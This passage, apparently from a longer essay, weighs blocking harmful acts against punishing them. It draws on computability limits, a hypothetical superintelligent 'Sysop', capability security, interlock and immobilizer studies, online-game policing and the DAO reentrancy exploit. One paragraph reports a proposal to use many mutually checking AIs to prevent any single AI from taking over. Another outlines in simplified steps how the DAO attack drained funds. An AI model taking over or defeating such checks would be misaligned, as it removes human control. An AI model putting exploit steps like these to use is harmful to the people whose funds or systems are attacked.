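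In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose the Sysop had a test that always gave the right answer about torment. A would-be torturer submits a program that tries whole numbers one after another in some equation, and starts to torment a mind if it finds a solution. The search itself hurts nobody, so the program is harmful only if the equation has a solution. The test would show, for any such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. But in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no single method can do this for all equations built from addition and multiplication, so the Sysop can't have a test that is always right.

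Strictly, Rice's theorem is about a program's results, and a program might torment a mind without producing any. The argument about equations also covers this case, because it concerns only whether the program ever reaches a certain step. Hamlen and colleagues likewise point out that, in computer security, guaranteeing in advance that a program will never take a forbidden step is as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can solve this problem. Any test that always gives an answer must therefore pass some harmful programs or refuse some harmless ones.

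A monitor that watches the program run has an easier task, because it could let the search for a solution continue for a thousand years and step in only if the torment was about to start. Real monitors use this method to enforce many rules that no advance test could. For instance, a monitor can keep every program from overwriting the part of a disk that starts the computer, since each write is a visible step.

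Torment is harder to catch, because a program that hurts a mind makes no special request to do so. It adds and copies numbers, as a weather forecasting program does, and the monitor would have to detect suffering in the arithmetic. If detection took a while, the mind would suffer in the meantime, and halting the program would not undo that.

### Caps on running time and proofs of safety

These results concern all possible programs, but many particular programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that adds up a grocery bill clearly torments no one. The proofs also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle a tester could follow it until it did. But even 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2<sup>1000</sup> states, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, so this is rarely practical.

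Limiting the running time also makes questions decidable. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of checking whether a program always stops within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a tester can try every input of that length. With only two possible symbols, that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> inputs, although a clever tester could skip most of them. To be sure that every program eventually stops, a system could run only those that pass this test, but it would then refuse a harmless program that needed 101 steps.

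Running a program to check whether it breaks the rule against torment has a worse problem than slowness. If the program contains a mind, the test itself may make that mind suffer. The Sysop would have to judge the program by studying its code without running it.

*Proof-carrying code*, which Schneider describes and the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997, moves this work to the person who wants to run the program. The program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys the rule, and a machine checks the proof before the program runs. This check is mechanical, though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. At first people had to write the proofs by hand, but for certain rules a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, can now produce them automatically.

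A system that runs only programs proved safe will refuse harmless programs that nobody has proved safe, and some of these have no proof at all. If every harmless program had a proof, a tester could search through all possible proofs while following the program to see whether it ever took the forbidden step. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would give a general test for whether a program is harmless, and no such test can exist. Because the offense is rare, most of the people refused would be innocent. For example, a designer who wanted to fill a game with lifelike characters might be unable to prove that none of them could suffer.

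No test can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will obey the rule about overwriting the disk, even though that rule is perfectly clear. This limit is therefore separate from the difficulty of defining torment. Even with a magical device that answered any precise question about a program, people would still have to choose the question. They would have to decide whether a character that screams when a player hits it feels anything, or whether a mind that chooses to run a simulated marathon is a victim. Proof-carrying code makes this problem more urgent, because the machine checks a program only against the written definition. If the definition left out some kind of suffering, a torturer could supply a valid proof and run a program that causes it.

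### Limiting access instead of judging acts

The computer scientist Mark Miller has long promoted a different kind of *blocking*, which gives a program no means of doing harm, so no monitor has to judge what it does. Miller and Shapiro complain in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that a solitaire game on an ordinary computer runs with all of the player's powers. It could read her email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules. The game needs only a window to draw in, her mouse clicks and perhaps one file for saving the game.

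*Object-capability* security, which builds on work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966, would give the game only those things. Each program holds references, each of which identifies something and grants permission to use it. A program can affect something only by sending a message through a reference it holds, and it can't forge or guess references. It can get a new reference only by creating something itself or by receiving the reference from a program that already holds it. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of programs, neither group can ever affect the other, whatever their programmers intended.

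People can work out some limits on harm from a map of who holds which references. Suppose Alice's program can read a password file and Bob's can't. If no path connects Bob to Alice or to the file, we can be sure he will never read it. If Alice can send Bob messages, he might, because she could copy the file out for him. This analysis leaves out information that leaks accidentally, such as through how busy the computer is.

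Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that an owner can take back a capability after handing it over, which critics have denied. Alice can give Bob a reference to a small go-between program that forwards his requests to the file, and turn off the go-between when she likes. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017), developed a logic for proving that arrangements of this general kind protect a program's private data from unknown code.

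In a society of uploads, capabilities would solve some problems that the Sysop has. Nobody could alter a woman's mind unless she had given them access to it. She could give access to a surgeon and refuse it to an attacker, so the system would not need to distinguish surgery from assault. But it would not protect her from a surgeon who misused that access. Peterson and colleagues accept that limits on access miss some harms, such as those caused by someone who profits from misbehaving. They would combine the limits with inspection, rewards and reputation.

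They also conclude that a designer who could reliably limit what an AI does should use that ability to keep any single AI from taking over, instead of trying to build a perfect dictator. Many AIs would then serve different people and check one another, on computers secure enough to hold them to agreed rules. They argue that most of the techniques for building such computers date from the 1960s and 1970s, but that the world has put trillions of dollars into software with weaker foundations and is reluctant to start again.

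Capabilities give a mind the least protection from its own creator, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky most. In the model that Miller and Shapiro describe, whoever creates a new program receives the only reference to it, and the program starts with only the references its creator supplies. If the program is a mind, it can't reach anyone else or be reached by them unless its creator allows it. The rules that keep strangers from interfering with each other would therefore also keep a tortured child from getting help. The system could give every new mind a connection to the outside that its creator couldn't cut, but then it would have to identify which programs are minds.

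### Duties to act

A baby can die of neglect, and so can a newly created mind that depends on somebody for computing power, teaching and company. A Sysop can't prevent this by refusing requests, because a guardian can neglect a child without making any. A capability lets a guardian help the child but can't make him do it.

A system can add more blocks without breaking any prohibition because, as Schneider observes, ruling out further runs never breaks a safety property. A community in the Sysop's world could therefore add its own, stricter prohibitions without undermining the Sysop's. But an extra block can make someone fail in a duty. If the system halts a guardian's program because he tried to rob a neighbor, nobody is left to look after the child.

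A system that controlled the substrate could pause the child as well, so that no time passed for it until the guardian came back. The child would not be hungry or lonely, but it would not grow up either.

A computer system can enforce some duties exactly by making them conditions on an earlier act. For example, the Sysop could refuse to create a new citizen until the parent had handed over Yudkowsky's minimum of computing power. This method works for anything a parent can supply in advance, but not for patience or most of what a child learns from being with people.

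The Sysop could also care for the child itself, much as an edit automaton inserts a missing step. The child would then depend on the Sysop's willingness to act, with no further monitor to make it do so. If the parents are to provide the care, society has to rely on their affection or on the threat of a *sanction*. A father who fears losing custody may get up at night for his child, though blocking his actions could not make him do it.

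## Experiments and field studies of people whose choices were removed

Brownsword fears that people who cannot do wrong will gradually stop acting out of respect for one another. Economists have tested something close to this in the laboratory by taking away people's most selfish options and recording what they chose from the rest. Governments have also required locks in millions of cars, and researchers have counted the arrests, thefts and deaths that followed.

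### A minimum gift between strangers

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired strangers for a single anonymous game. One player, the agent, had 120 points, which the experimenters would exchange for money. The other, the principal, had none. The agent could give the principal any number of points, and the experimenters doubled the gift. An agent who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing.

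Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. The minimum was a very small-scale form of *blocking*. Agents stated what they would give in each case before they learned the principal's decision, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded with and without the minimum.

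| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when left free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The minimum lowered the average gift in every version, and the weakest minimum halved it. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. Many principals seem to have expected this. When the available minimum was 10 points, 71 percent chose not to impose it.

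A minimum makes selfish agents give more but can make generous agents give less, so the average gift can rise or fall. Suppose that without a minimum, four agents out of ten would give nothing and six would give 40 points each, for an average of 24. A minimum of 10 would raise the average to 28 if the generous six still gave 40. But if they resent the minimum and give only 20, the average falls to 16. In this example, the principal gains from control only if the generous agents cut their gifts by less than about 7 points. A higher minimum forces selfish agents to give more, which helps explain why a minimum of 20 did the principals much less harm than a minimum of 5.

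How the two effects balance seems to depend on who is playing. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students in all. They again found that control made some agents less generous, but unlike in the original study, the loss was usually too small to cancel most of what the principal gained from the selfish agents. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

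The same researchers also asked their students how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces with and without controls. The answers were as negative about control as those in the original study, even though the students had reacted more mildly in the game. To investigate this mismatch, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. Here, the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People may therefore express more resentment of a restriction when they have no money at stake. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask drivers how they would feel about a speed limiter.

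The game differs from most of the blocks in this debate because the agents could still respond by giving less. An agent who resented a minimum of 10 could drop from 40 points to 10, whereas a would-be burglar who resents window bars gives the householder nothing that he could withhold in response. The result applies better to places where people do more than the rules require, such as an office where staff stay late to finish a job. A manager who locks their computers' web browsers might lose more work through lost goodwill than she gains by preventing browsing.

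Who imposes the restriction also matters. Kosfeld and Falk ran another version in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, set a minimum of 10 for every agent. These agents gave considerably more than agents whose own principal had chosen the same minimum. Both groups had the same options, so the difference must come from what the agents thought the principal's choice implied about them. A speed limiter required in every new car resembles the experimenters' minimum because it doesn't imply distrust of any particular driver. A limiter that a judge orders for one driver, or that a father installs in his daughter's car, is more like the minimum chosen by the principal.

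### Programmers who automated a speed limit

The agents in these games knew exactly what the minimum was. In the real world, anyone who wants to block an act or punish it automatically must first turn a law into precise instructions. A speed limit looks like the easiest law to start with. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested how programmers would do this. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes, they gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds from one car's hour-long commute. Each programmer worked alone to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

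Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which students had two weeks to write programs that issue speeding tickets. The researchers told some students to follow "the letter of the law" and gave others a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. For the same journey, some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every reading above the limit. Some students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would have.

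Much of the variation came from questions that had never needed a legal answer. An officer with a radar gun takes one reading, but a sensor in the car takes them continuously. If the sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who spends one minute at 27 miles per hour in a 25 zone has committed either one offense or 60, and at $200 each she owes either $200 or $12,000. The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. On hilly roads, the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with cruise control set to it, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

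These programs automated punishment, and blocking speeding instead would avoid some of their problems. A speed limiter never has to decide whether a minute of speeding is one offense or 60, because it prevents the speeding. It still needs a tolerance, a map of the limits and some way to handle steep hills. A driver can contest 60 absurd tickets before a judge, but if a limiter brakes too hard on a hill, the mistake takes effect before anyone can review it. The experiment measured only what programmers did, so it can't show how drivers would respond to either system.

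Besides writing a specification, another remedy is to put a lawyer on the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law*, using part of the American bankruptcy statute. Fifteen teams built tools to ask a person about her circumstances and tell her how the law applied. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Most of the tools gave wrong advice and treated the law as stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped. The participants did not notice these errors, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident that their tools would be useful.

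The teams were small groups of students, so professionals with more time might do better. But Escher and colleagues note that many real legal tools also come from hurried teams with little training across the two fields. Colorado's benefits software, for instance, asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that didn't appear in the law. If translation errors tend to make rules harsher, a government that builds a block from a statute should expect *over-blocking* and not rely on the builders to find it.

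In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, the West Point group (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. They argue that a government that automates one of these should deliberately keep human judgment and some inefficiency in the others. For example, a red-light camera could detect every violation while a person decides which ones deserve a ticket.

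Their rule is hard to apply to a block, because nobody can review each refusal as it happens. Hartzog and colleagues share Brownsword's worry about people who cannot choose to obey, but their experiment offers no evidence about it, because no driver received any of the tickets.

### Ignition locks while fitted and after removal

Alcohol ignition locks come closer to a test of what blocking does to people, because courts impose them for a limited time and researchers can compare drivers' records before, during and after. The best early evidence comes from a Maryland study, *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers with Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (1999). Beck, Rauch and colleagues followed 1,387 repeat offenders whom the state had randomly assigned to either a year with a lock or its usual program.

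During that year, 2.4 percent of the drivers assigned a lock committed another alcohol-related traffic offense, compared with 6.7 percent of the others. The lock therefore cut repeat offending by nearly two thirds. Some drivers assigned a lock still reoffended, partly because an offender can borrow a car without one. Once the locks came off, the groups' rates no longer differed significantly.

Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 later studies in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* and found the same pattern. In the median result, drivers with a lock were 67 percent less likely to be rearrested than drivers without one. After the locks were removed, their rearrest rate returned to about that of comparable offenders.

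This return to old behavior could mean that the lock had weakened the drivers' self-control, as Brownsword's argument might suggest, or only that the lock had never improved it. If the lock had weakened their self-control, they should offend more often after its removal than similar drivers who never had one, whereas the two groups should offend equally often if it had no effect.

Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004), in *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, used randomized evidence to compare drivers who had had an ignition lock with drivers who had not. After the locks were removed, the first group was 1.33 times as likely to reoffend, but the margin of error runs from 0.72 to 2.46, so the true effect could be anything from a 28 percent reduction to well over double the risk. The data do not rule out the possibility that the lock eroded drivers' own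 restraint, but they give no good reason to believe it did. The results are explained well enough if the lock did not reform drivers.

Reform seems to require more than an ignition lock. Florida requires treatment for drivers whose locks repeatedly record them trying to start the car after drinking. In *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance*, Voas, Tippetts and colleagues (2016) found that these drivers reoffended about a third less often after the locks were removed than comparable drivers who had not had the treatment. The locks' records identified who needed help, so a block can reveal bad motives as well as hide them if it logs attempts and someone reviews the log.

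None of these studies covers the people Brownsword and Rich worry about most, the considerate drivers who might stop asking themselves whether they are fit to drive. Courts order locks for people who have already driven drunk, often more than once, so these drivers had no habit of restraint for a lock to destroy.

The effect on deaths is harder to measure, since no state assigns its laws at random. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016), in *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States*, compared 18 states that required locks for everyone convicted of drunk driving with 32 that did not. The stricter states had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths a year per 100,000 people, after adjustment, about 15 percent fewer than the 5.5 in the other states. They estimated that the laws had saved 915 lives. McGinty, Tung and colleagues (2017), in *Ignition Interlock Laws*,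 used a longer period and found a smaller effect, a fall of 7 percent in the rate at which drunk drivers were involved in fatal crashes. They estimated that the laws had prevented about 1,250 fatal crashes. States that adopt strict lock laws may also police drunk driving harder, and neither study can fully separate the effects of the two.

Court-ordered ignition locks can't prevent most drunk-driving deaths, however well they work, because courts have no grounds to order them for drivers without a recent conviction. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of car safety, fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal crashes has a recent conviction for drunk driving.

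### Immobilizers and the thieves who adapted

Since October 1998, the European Union has required every new passenger car sold there to have an electronic immobilizer, which keeps the engine from starting without the right key. Thieves had commonly started cars by connecting the ignition wires, which doesn't work on a car with an immobilizer. The immobilizer is also an *impossibility structure* in Rich's sense.

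The European rule gave researchers a natural experiment because it took effect suddenly. A plain comparison between cars with and without good security can mislead, because cars with good security are usually newer, and new and old cars attract different thieves. This weakens some of the other evidence, such as *Engine Immobilizers Australia*, in which the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates Australia's immobilizers effective because thieves took fewer cars that had them than cars that did not. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998, while other security features spread more gradually. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used this sudden change to compare theft rates, model by model, for cars built before and after it.

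Their published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that car theft fell by about 40 percent, after subtracting the extra thefts of older cars without the device. The immobilizer cost about 50 euros per car, and it took 34 of them, or 1,700 euros, to prevent one theft. These numbers are roughly consistent with the Dutch theft rate in 1995, when about 0.5 percent of cars were stolen each year. If a car lasts 15 years, thieves would steal two or three of every 34 cars at that rate, and a 40 percent reduction would prevent about one of those thefts.

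As Becker's model would predict, some thieves turned to cars that were still easy to steal. Van Ours and Vollaard found substantial displacement to older cars during the first ten years, but no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles. Professional thieves who wanted newer cars to sell soon ran out of unprotected ones, but joyriders could still take old cars, and replacing nearly the whole fleet takes about 25 years. Owners of older cars, who tend to have less money, therefore suffered some of the thefts that would otherwise have fallen on owners of newer cars.

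Thieves can't see from the street whether a car has an immobilizer, so they risk wasting their effort on any car. This might have protected some older cars too, but Dutch license plates weakened the effect because their letters and numbers show roughly when a car was built.

Other thieves got around the device by stealing keys from homes, changing rooms or the jackets of people eating in restaurants, or by hauling cars away on trucks. After about ten years, skilled thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. The immobilizer had made theft practically impossible for a joyrider with a screwdriver, but in an organized gang, one person could work out how to defeat it and teach others. If a mandate specifies one device forever, that device will slowly go from preventing theft to merely inconveniencing thieves.

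The immobilizer provides almost no evidence of how removing a choice affects honest people, because they never noticed it. The car still starts when its owner puts the key in, which is probably why no movement arose to abolish the device.

### What drivers have accepted

In the United States, 1974 car models had a seat-belt interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. A heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also keep the car from starting. Observers counted many more belted drivers in these cars than in the previous year's models, but many owners disconnected the system or fastened the belts and sat on them. After receiving many complaints, Congress barred regulators in October 1974 from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

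Belt use rose later through fines, advertising and louder reminders. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts, with a fine for those who didn't, and nearly every other state followed. By 2023 NHTSA's observers found about 92 percent of front-seat occupants wearing belts. The increase took decades, and many people died unbelted in the meantime. But fines that most drivers could tolerate eventually raised belt use more than the ignition interlock, which Congress abolished within about a year.

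The alcohol detection system that Rich assessed in 2013 is meant to avoid the interlock's unpopularity by requiring nothing of sober drivers. NHTSA and the carmakers began the research in 2008. They have worked on two sensors, one that measures alcohol in the air the driver breathes out and one that shines infrared light into a fingertip. If either works well enough, sober drivers will drive away as usual and have no more reason to resent the sensor than to resent the immobilizer.

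The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directed NHTSA to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Rich had not expected any legislature to go this far soon. The technology may measure blood alcohol or monitor how the person drives, but it must work passively, without requiring the driver to blow into a tube. The statute cites an estimate that such systems could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year, several times the total number that court-ordered locks appear to have prevented.

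NHTSA was due to issue a final rule by November 2024, but by then it had published only an early notice, in January of that year, asking for comments and evidence about what the technology could do. Opponents say the mandate requires a "kill switch" and worry about who could use it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment that would have cut off the mandate's funding.

Accuracy is a harder obstacle than politics. Suppose a sensor wrongly refuses a sober driver once in every 10,000 starts. Someone who drives four times a day would be wrongly refused about once in seven years, and might forgive it. But 200 million such drivers would suffer 80,000 mistaken refusals a day, and reporters could easily find some who had missed a birth or been stranded in the snow. The regulator could face a revolt similar to the one over the seat-belt interlock, even if each driver's experience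 were far better.

When the European Union regulated speeding, it avoided this problem by leaving drivers in control. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has needed intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs or uses a digital map to find the limit. Manufacturers can choose whether the system slows the car automatically, pushes back on the accelerator pedal, makes the pedal vibrate or only sounds a warning. If the system slows the car, the driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder. She can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car.

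Any driver can override the European system at any moment, without giving a reason or alerting the police, so it does not block speeding. It reminds drivers who have gone over the limit unintentionally, and it makes deliberate speeding slightly more annoying.

Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What Benefit Does Intelligent Speed Adaptation Deliver*, analyzed British trials of a speed limiter that drivers could overrule. It reduced speeding overall, but drivers tended to overrule it on the roads where it was perhaps needed most. A father can use the override to get to hospital, but a man who is late for a football match can use it too. Europe has accepted this drawback so that it could put the device into every new car without the kind of revolt that ended the seat-belt interlock.

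### Printers that refuse gun parts

Some American politicians now want blocks built into 3D printers as well as cars. These printers build objects layer by layer from digital designs, and people have used them to make guns without serial numbers. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed that printers sold in the state include software to stop them from making gun parts. Legislators in Washington State introduced a bill with the same aim that month.

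Color photocopiers offer an encouraging precedent for stopping 3D printers from making gun parts, though gun parts are harder to detect than banknotes. Many color photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and few people object, since hardly anyone has a good reason to try. A banknote is a fixed image that a central bank can design so that machines recognize it, whereas a gun part can have many shapes, and a maker can stretch it, cut it in two or join it to something harmless before printing. The printer also receives only instructions for moving a nozzle and melting plastic, so its software would have to determine from these whether a tube with a slot belongs to a gun, a toy or a bicycle pump.

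A filter that compared designs with a list of known gun files would stop careless users and rarely block harmless objects such as bicycle pumps. One that tried to recognize every possible gun part would block many harmless objects. Either would need a *supporting restriction*, because hobbyists can build a printer from ordinary components and run free software that anyone may edit. To make the block effective, a state would have to forbid people from changing the software on machines they own, as American copyright law forbids tools for breaking digital locks. The ban would affect every hobbyist, but a criminal could still buy a printer elsewhere or buy a gun.

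### Evidence about motives

Findings from the laboratory and the field seem to conflict on how blocking affects people. Kosfeld and Falk found that motivation fell when one person restricted another, whereas the field studies mostly found less crime and no clear damage. This is partly because they measured different things. The experiment recorded how much people gave beyond the minimum. Police records show whether a person drove drunk or stole a car, but not how much they cared about other people.

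The restrictions also differed in how much distrust they expressed. A principal who imposed a minimum showed one agent that she expected him to be stingy. A court that orders a lock shows similar distrust of an offender, with better reason, but an immobilizer implies no distrust of an honest owner. If most of the harm comes from distrust, a universal block should damage motives less than a targeted one, even though it restricts far more people. This would support Beyleveld and Brownsword's view that a block on everybody is easier to justify than a block on a few suspects.

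The clearest field evidence that enforcement can weaken a motive comes from a study of a penalty. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Six of the centers introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centers roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed at that level after the centers dropped the fine.

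Parents' behavior was worse after the fine ended than before it began, as would be expected if the fine had eroded their motive to be punctual. The ignition-lock studies have not shown this pattern. However, the fine was small, and a large one might have kept parents punctual while it lasted. The parents had also mostly been considerate before the fine, whereas the locks went to convicted drunk drivers, so the comparison does not prove that blocks erode motives less than fines do. A fairer test would put speed limiters in the cars of randomly chosen careful drivers, remove them after a year or two, and check whether those drivers then passed schools faster than careful drivers who had never had limiters.

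## What happened in online worlds, smart contracts and copyright filters

Everything a player does in an online game is a request to the company's computer, which can reject it. She can't get around this the way a driver can avoid a speed limiter by borrowing another car. Online games are therefore small working versions of the *substrate* in Yudkowsky's Sysop scenario, and their operators have been choosing between blocking harmful acts and punishing them since the early 1990s. Programs that hold money and filters that check videos for copyright infringement work similarly, with more at stake.

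### LambdaMOO and the voodoo doll

In LambdaMOO, a text-only online world, players typed what their characters said and did, and everyone in the same virtual room read it. Players could also write small programs and add them to the world. In 1993 a player called Mr. Bungle used one of these programs, a "voodoo doll" that displayed actions under other players' names. The Daily Beast's *The Original Internet Abuse Story* recounts how he made another player appear to perform sex acts. In "A Rape in Cyberspace", the journalist Julian Dibbell described the assault and the quarrel that followed.

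The software had let Mr. Bungle do all this, and no written rule forbade it. LambdaMOO's administrators, whom players called wizards, had recently announced that they would stop settling social disputes. A victim known as legba asked them to "toad" Mr. Bungle, which meant destroying his character, and more than 50 people backed her within a day. Others thought he should go free because nobody had banned what he did. The players met but reached no decision, and afterwards one wizard destroyed the character on his own authority.

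Players already had a command that hid another player's messages from whoever used it. It could have kept legba from seeing the text, but everyone else in the room would still have read it. The wizards could have removed every program like the doll, but this would also have stopped friends from using one as a joke, since the software had no way to detect whether the person whose name appeared had agreed to it.

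Destroying the character was also a weak punishment. The game designer Raph Koster (1998) points out in *So Let's Get Practical* that an online offender can take on a new identity, abandoning the punished character. Dibbell reported that the man behind Mr. Bungle seemed to have come back under a new name.

LambdaMOO's head administrator then handed his powers to the players, who could vote on what the wizards should do. Koster writes that the administrator eventually had to take those powers back. Votes mattered only while the person who controlled the server chose to honor them, and anyone designing a government for people on a shared substrate would face the same problem.

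### Ultima Online's second land

Ultima Online, which opened in September 1997, was a medieval world where players could kill and rob one another outside the towns. Koster, its lead designer, wanted players to face real ethical choices, so he left most of the policing to them. Players who tried policing complained that they couldn't keep track of the killers, so the designers had the server track them. Their first system, "notoriety", put many kinds of behavior on a single scale, which made it a poor guide to who was dangerous. The next one, "reputation", tracked one kind of behavior and marked the worst offenders in red.

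These penalties did not bring the killing under control. Crooked Timber's *More Broadswords, Less Crime?* reports that players' attempts to organize against the killers achieved little. Koster concluded in *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling* that many people don't care how their victims feel, and that many perfectly nice people become insensitive online.

The usual alternative was a switch that let each player decide whether others could attack them. Koster disliked switches because players in earlier text games had constantly got around them. Someone who couldn't hit you could heal the monster you were fighting, or make you lose by casting a spell over the whole area. *A UO postmortem of sorts* (Koster, 2000) adds that even standing in someone's way could get them killed. To block attacks completely, a programmer would have had to think of every way one player could cause another's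 death.

In 2000 the company took the step anyway, on a larger scale. It made a copy of the world, called Trammel, where nobody could attack a player who had not agreed to fight. According to MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online*, the game had been losing more than 70 percent of its new players within 60 days, which Gordon Walton, the executive producer responsible, blamed on the killing. He says Trammel doubled the number of players. SUPERJUMP's *Ancient Worlds, Part 2* reports 100,000 subscribers in December 1998 and 250,000 in October 2000, which is consistent with his claim. But the number had been rising since the game opened, and Walton was recalling events from 15 years earlier, so it is hard to say how much of the growth Trammel caused.

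In Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015), Walton estimates that about 5 percent of the players who had already quit tried the game again, and that very few of those stayed. The game grew because newcomers stopped leaving.

The killers also lost something. They could still attack one another in the old land, but the easy victims they preferred had left. Walton also thought the game became less intense and less real for everybody, including the people Trammel protected.

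Koster had a moral objection that resembles Brownsword's. He argued that people who are safe from evil "don't get to be heroes anymore", because they can opt out of fighting it. He worried that players would learn to let "Daddy" solve their problems. He suggested giving players a safe zone only after they had once built a peaceful society themselves, so that they would know how it felt to do the work before the software took it over. I find this more persuasive for a game than for anything else. But players could be heroes only if other players were victims, and most of the new players who were victims were leaving.

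He later came to agree with much of this, and wrote that if he had to choose, he would keep the player who minded her own business over the one who forced others to play his game. Months after leaving the company, he thought of a punishment he wished he had tried, which was to take away a killer's ability to kill. It would have blocked known offenders, as a court-ordered ignition lock does, so honest players wouldn't have had to beat the killers in a fight every time.

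Trammel is good evidence about what people choose when they can have either kind of world. It is weaker evidence about a society where everyone must live under the block, because players who found Trammel dull could return to the old land or cancel their subscriptions. A player killed in the game lost only some belongings and time, so the case for blocking real murder is far stronger than the case for Trammel.

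### EVE Online's certain punishment

In the high-security regions of EVE Online, a game of trade and war in space that opened in 2003, players can attack each other illegally, but punishment is almost certain. Computer-controlled police called CONCORD destroy the attacker's ship. *CONCORD*, a help page from the game's maker, CCP Games, describes the police as "a force of retribution as opposed to one of protection".

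The police take some seconds to arrive, and EVE University, a guide for players, explains that they come faster in more secure systems. Attackers plan around the delay. Suppose a cargo ship can take 60,000 points of damage and each attacker does 300 points a second. If the police need 20 seconds, each attacker does 6,000 points before losing his ship, so ten of them can destroy the target. If the police need 10 seconds, it takes 20 attackers. In general, if the target can take *h* points, each attacker does *d* points a second for *t* seconds, and each attacking ship costs *c*, the attack costs

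*c* × *h* / (*dt*).

With ships worth 10 million credits each, the attackers need to expect loot worth 100 million in the first case and 200 million in the second. As *t* approaches zero, the loot they need rises without limit. Unlike a fine sent by mail, a punishment that disables the offender can therefore block the act if it arrives fast enough.

Many players attack anyway and accept the punishment. According to CCP Games' *Capsuleers*, the police and automatic guns destroyed 567,304 ships from 2008 to 2011, or 388 a day. The company then stopped paying insurance on ships that the police destroyed, which made each attack more expensive. It expected fewer losses, but the number rose slightly, apparently because so many people were carrying valuable cargo. This is consistent with Becker's model, since the company had raised the cost of an attack but had not reduced the gain.

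Even this punishment depends on a less automatic one, imposed by staff. Some players found a way to flee after a crime and make further attacks before the police caught them. The software still allowed this, but CCP Games' *Exploit notification* declared it a violation of the game's policy and warned that staff would act against the accounts of people who did it.

Robbers in EVE lose only game money, and many of them regard robbery as part of the fun, so we can't use their numbers to estimate how many people would rob a real truck if arrest were certain.

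### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

The company that ran EVE could tell players that a gap in the software did not give them permission to exploit it, but the people who put money into the DAO had deliberately chosen to do without a company in that role.

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money on a blockchain. Anyone can send it money, and it pays out when somebody calls one of its functions and meets the conditions. Many computers run the same program and compare the results, so no clerk can refuse a payment or take it back. Even the programmer can't change the program unless he has provided a way to do so.

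The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund built this way on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. In the spring of 2016 it collected ether worth about $150 million. Members would vote on which projects to fund, and a member who disagreed with the others could move her share into a separate fund. In simplified form, the program handled a withdrawal in two steps:

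1. Send the member her share.
2. Reduce her recorded balance to zero.

But a member could also be a program, and Ethereum runs a program when it receives a payment. The attacker wrote one that requested another withdrawal each time it was paid. The fund had not yet reached the second step, so its records still showed the full balance, and it paid again. A member with 100 coins who repeated this 20 times would receive 2,000. Swapping the two steps would have prevented this, because the balance would already have been zero when the second request arrived. On June 17, 2016, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a separate fund.

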